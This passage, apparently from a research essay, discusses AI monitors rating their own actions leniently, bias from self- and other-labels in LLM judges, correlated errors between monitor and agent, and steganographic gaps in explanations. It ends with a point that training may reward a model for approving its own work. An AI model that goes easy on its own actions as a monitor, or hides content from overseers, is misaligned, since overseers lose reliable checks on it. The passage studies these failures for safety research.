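The layout of the conversation can't fully explain the leniency. When GPT-5's fixes were presented to Claude Sonnet 4 as its own earlier output, it still separated working fixes from broken ones 99% of the time. Models were most lenient when they had actually produced the action, so a developer who tests a monitor on ready-made examples could easily miss the problem.

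The text alone doesn't seem to cause the leniency either. In the discussion of *self attribution bias when ai monitors go easy on themselves*, a web post about the study, one of the researchers guesses that models rate their own and other models' code about equally in a fresh conversation. The leniency seems to occur only when a model judges its own work in a conversation that presents the work as its own.

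Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference to its ratings, usually less than half a point out of 10. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) appears to conflict with this result. The researchers had ten models choose 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, so the selections contained none of the models' own writing. Without labels, the models showed no preference for their own selections after the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness, and left out two judges whose scores barely varied. But all ten models gave higher scores to selections labelled "your own selection" than to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made them.

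The average difference was 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, close to the half-point that Khullar and colleagues regard as small. The researchers may disagree less about the effect's size than about whether it matters. Chae and colleagues also repeated their test with research proposals, where the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points out of 10 and slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

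Some recent models show very little of this bias. *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that telling the model a transcript was by Claude raised its ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The result for Opus 4.6 was similar, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 showed more favouritism. *The Quiet Bundling* found that coding agents running on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not review their own company's code more favourably. Neither result rules out leniency towards a model's own output in the same conversation, because statements about authorship are a poor test for it.

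Moving the action to a fresh conversation is an easy remedy for that leniency, but it won't help with correlated error, since the monitor will still treat 2100 as a leap year. Paraphrasing the agent's reasoning first might remove familiar wording, but it would leave the mistake in place. Using an unrelated monitor can help with both problems if it is capable enough. Chen and colleagues found that models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90, so a weak unrelated monitor could miss more faults than a strong copy of the agent.

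### From monitoring to explanation scoring

Sharing the agent's false beliefs makes a monitor worse at finding faults, but it makes a decoder better at predicting the agent. The baseline adjustment removes most of the decoder's advantage, but no equally simple correction exists for the faults a monitor misses.

Favouritism matters less in a decoding test, because researchers compare the decoder's prediction with a recorded answer or activation, and favouring the explanation doesn't make that prediction more accurate. It could still affect studies in which a language model grades the explanations directly, for example by judging whether an NLA's claims fit the text.

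Roytburg and colleagues' control could also be useful for explanations. Researchers could give a decoder its own explanations and another model's, choosing pairs that help an outside decoder equally. If the decoder still gained more from its own, that would be evidence that its explanations contain something only it can use. The steganographic gap is meant to detect the same thing.

Monitoring can also create an incentive that a decoding test doesn't. A monitor's verdict can decide whether an action goes ahead. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks, and an objection would stop the task, then training also rewards the model for approving its own work. An NLA's reconstructor isn't rewarded for making a false explanation look acceptable, so a model could decode its own explanations accurately and still be an unreliable monitor of its own actions.
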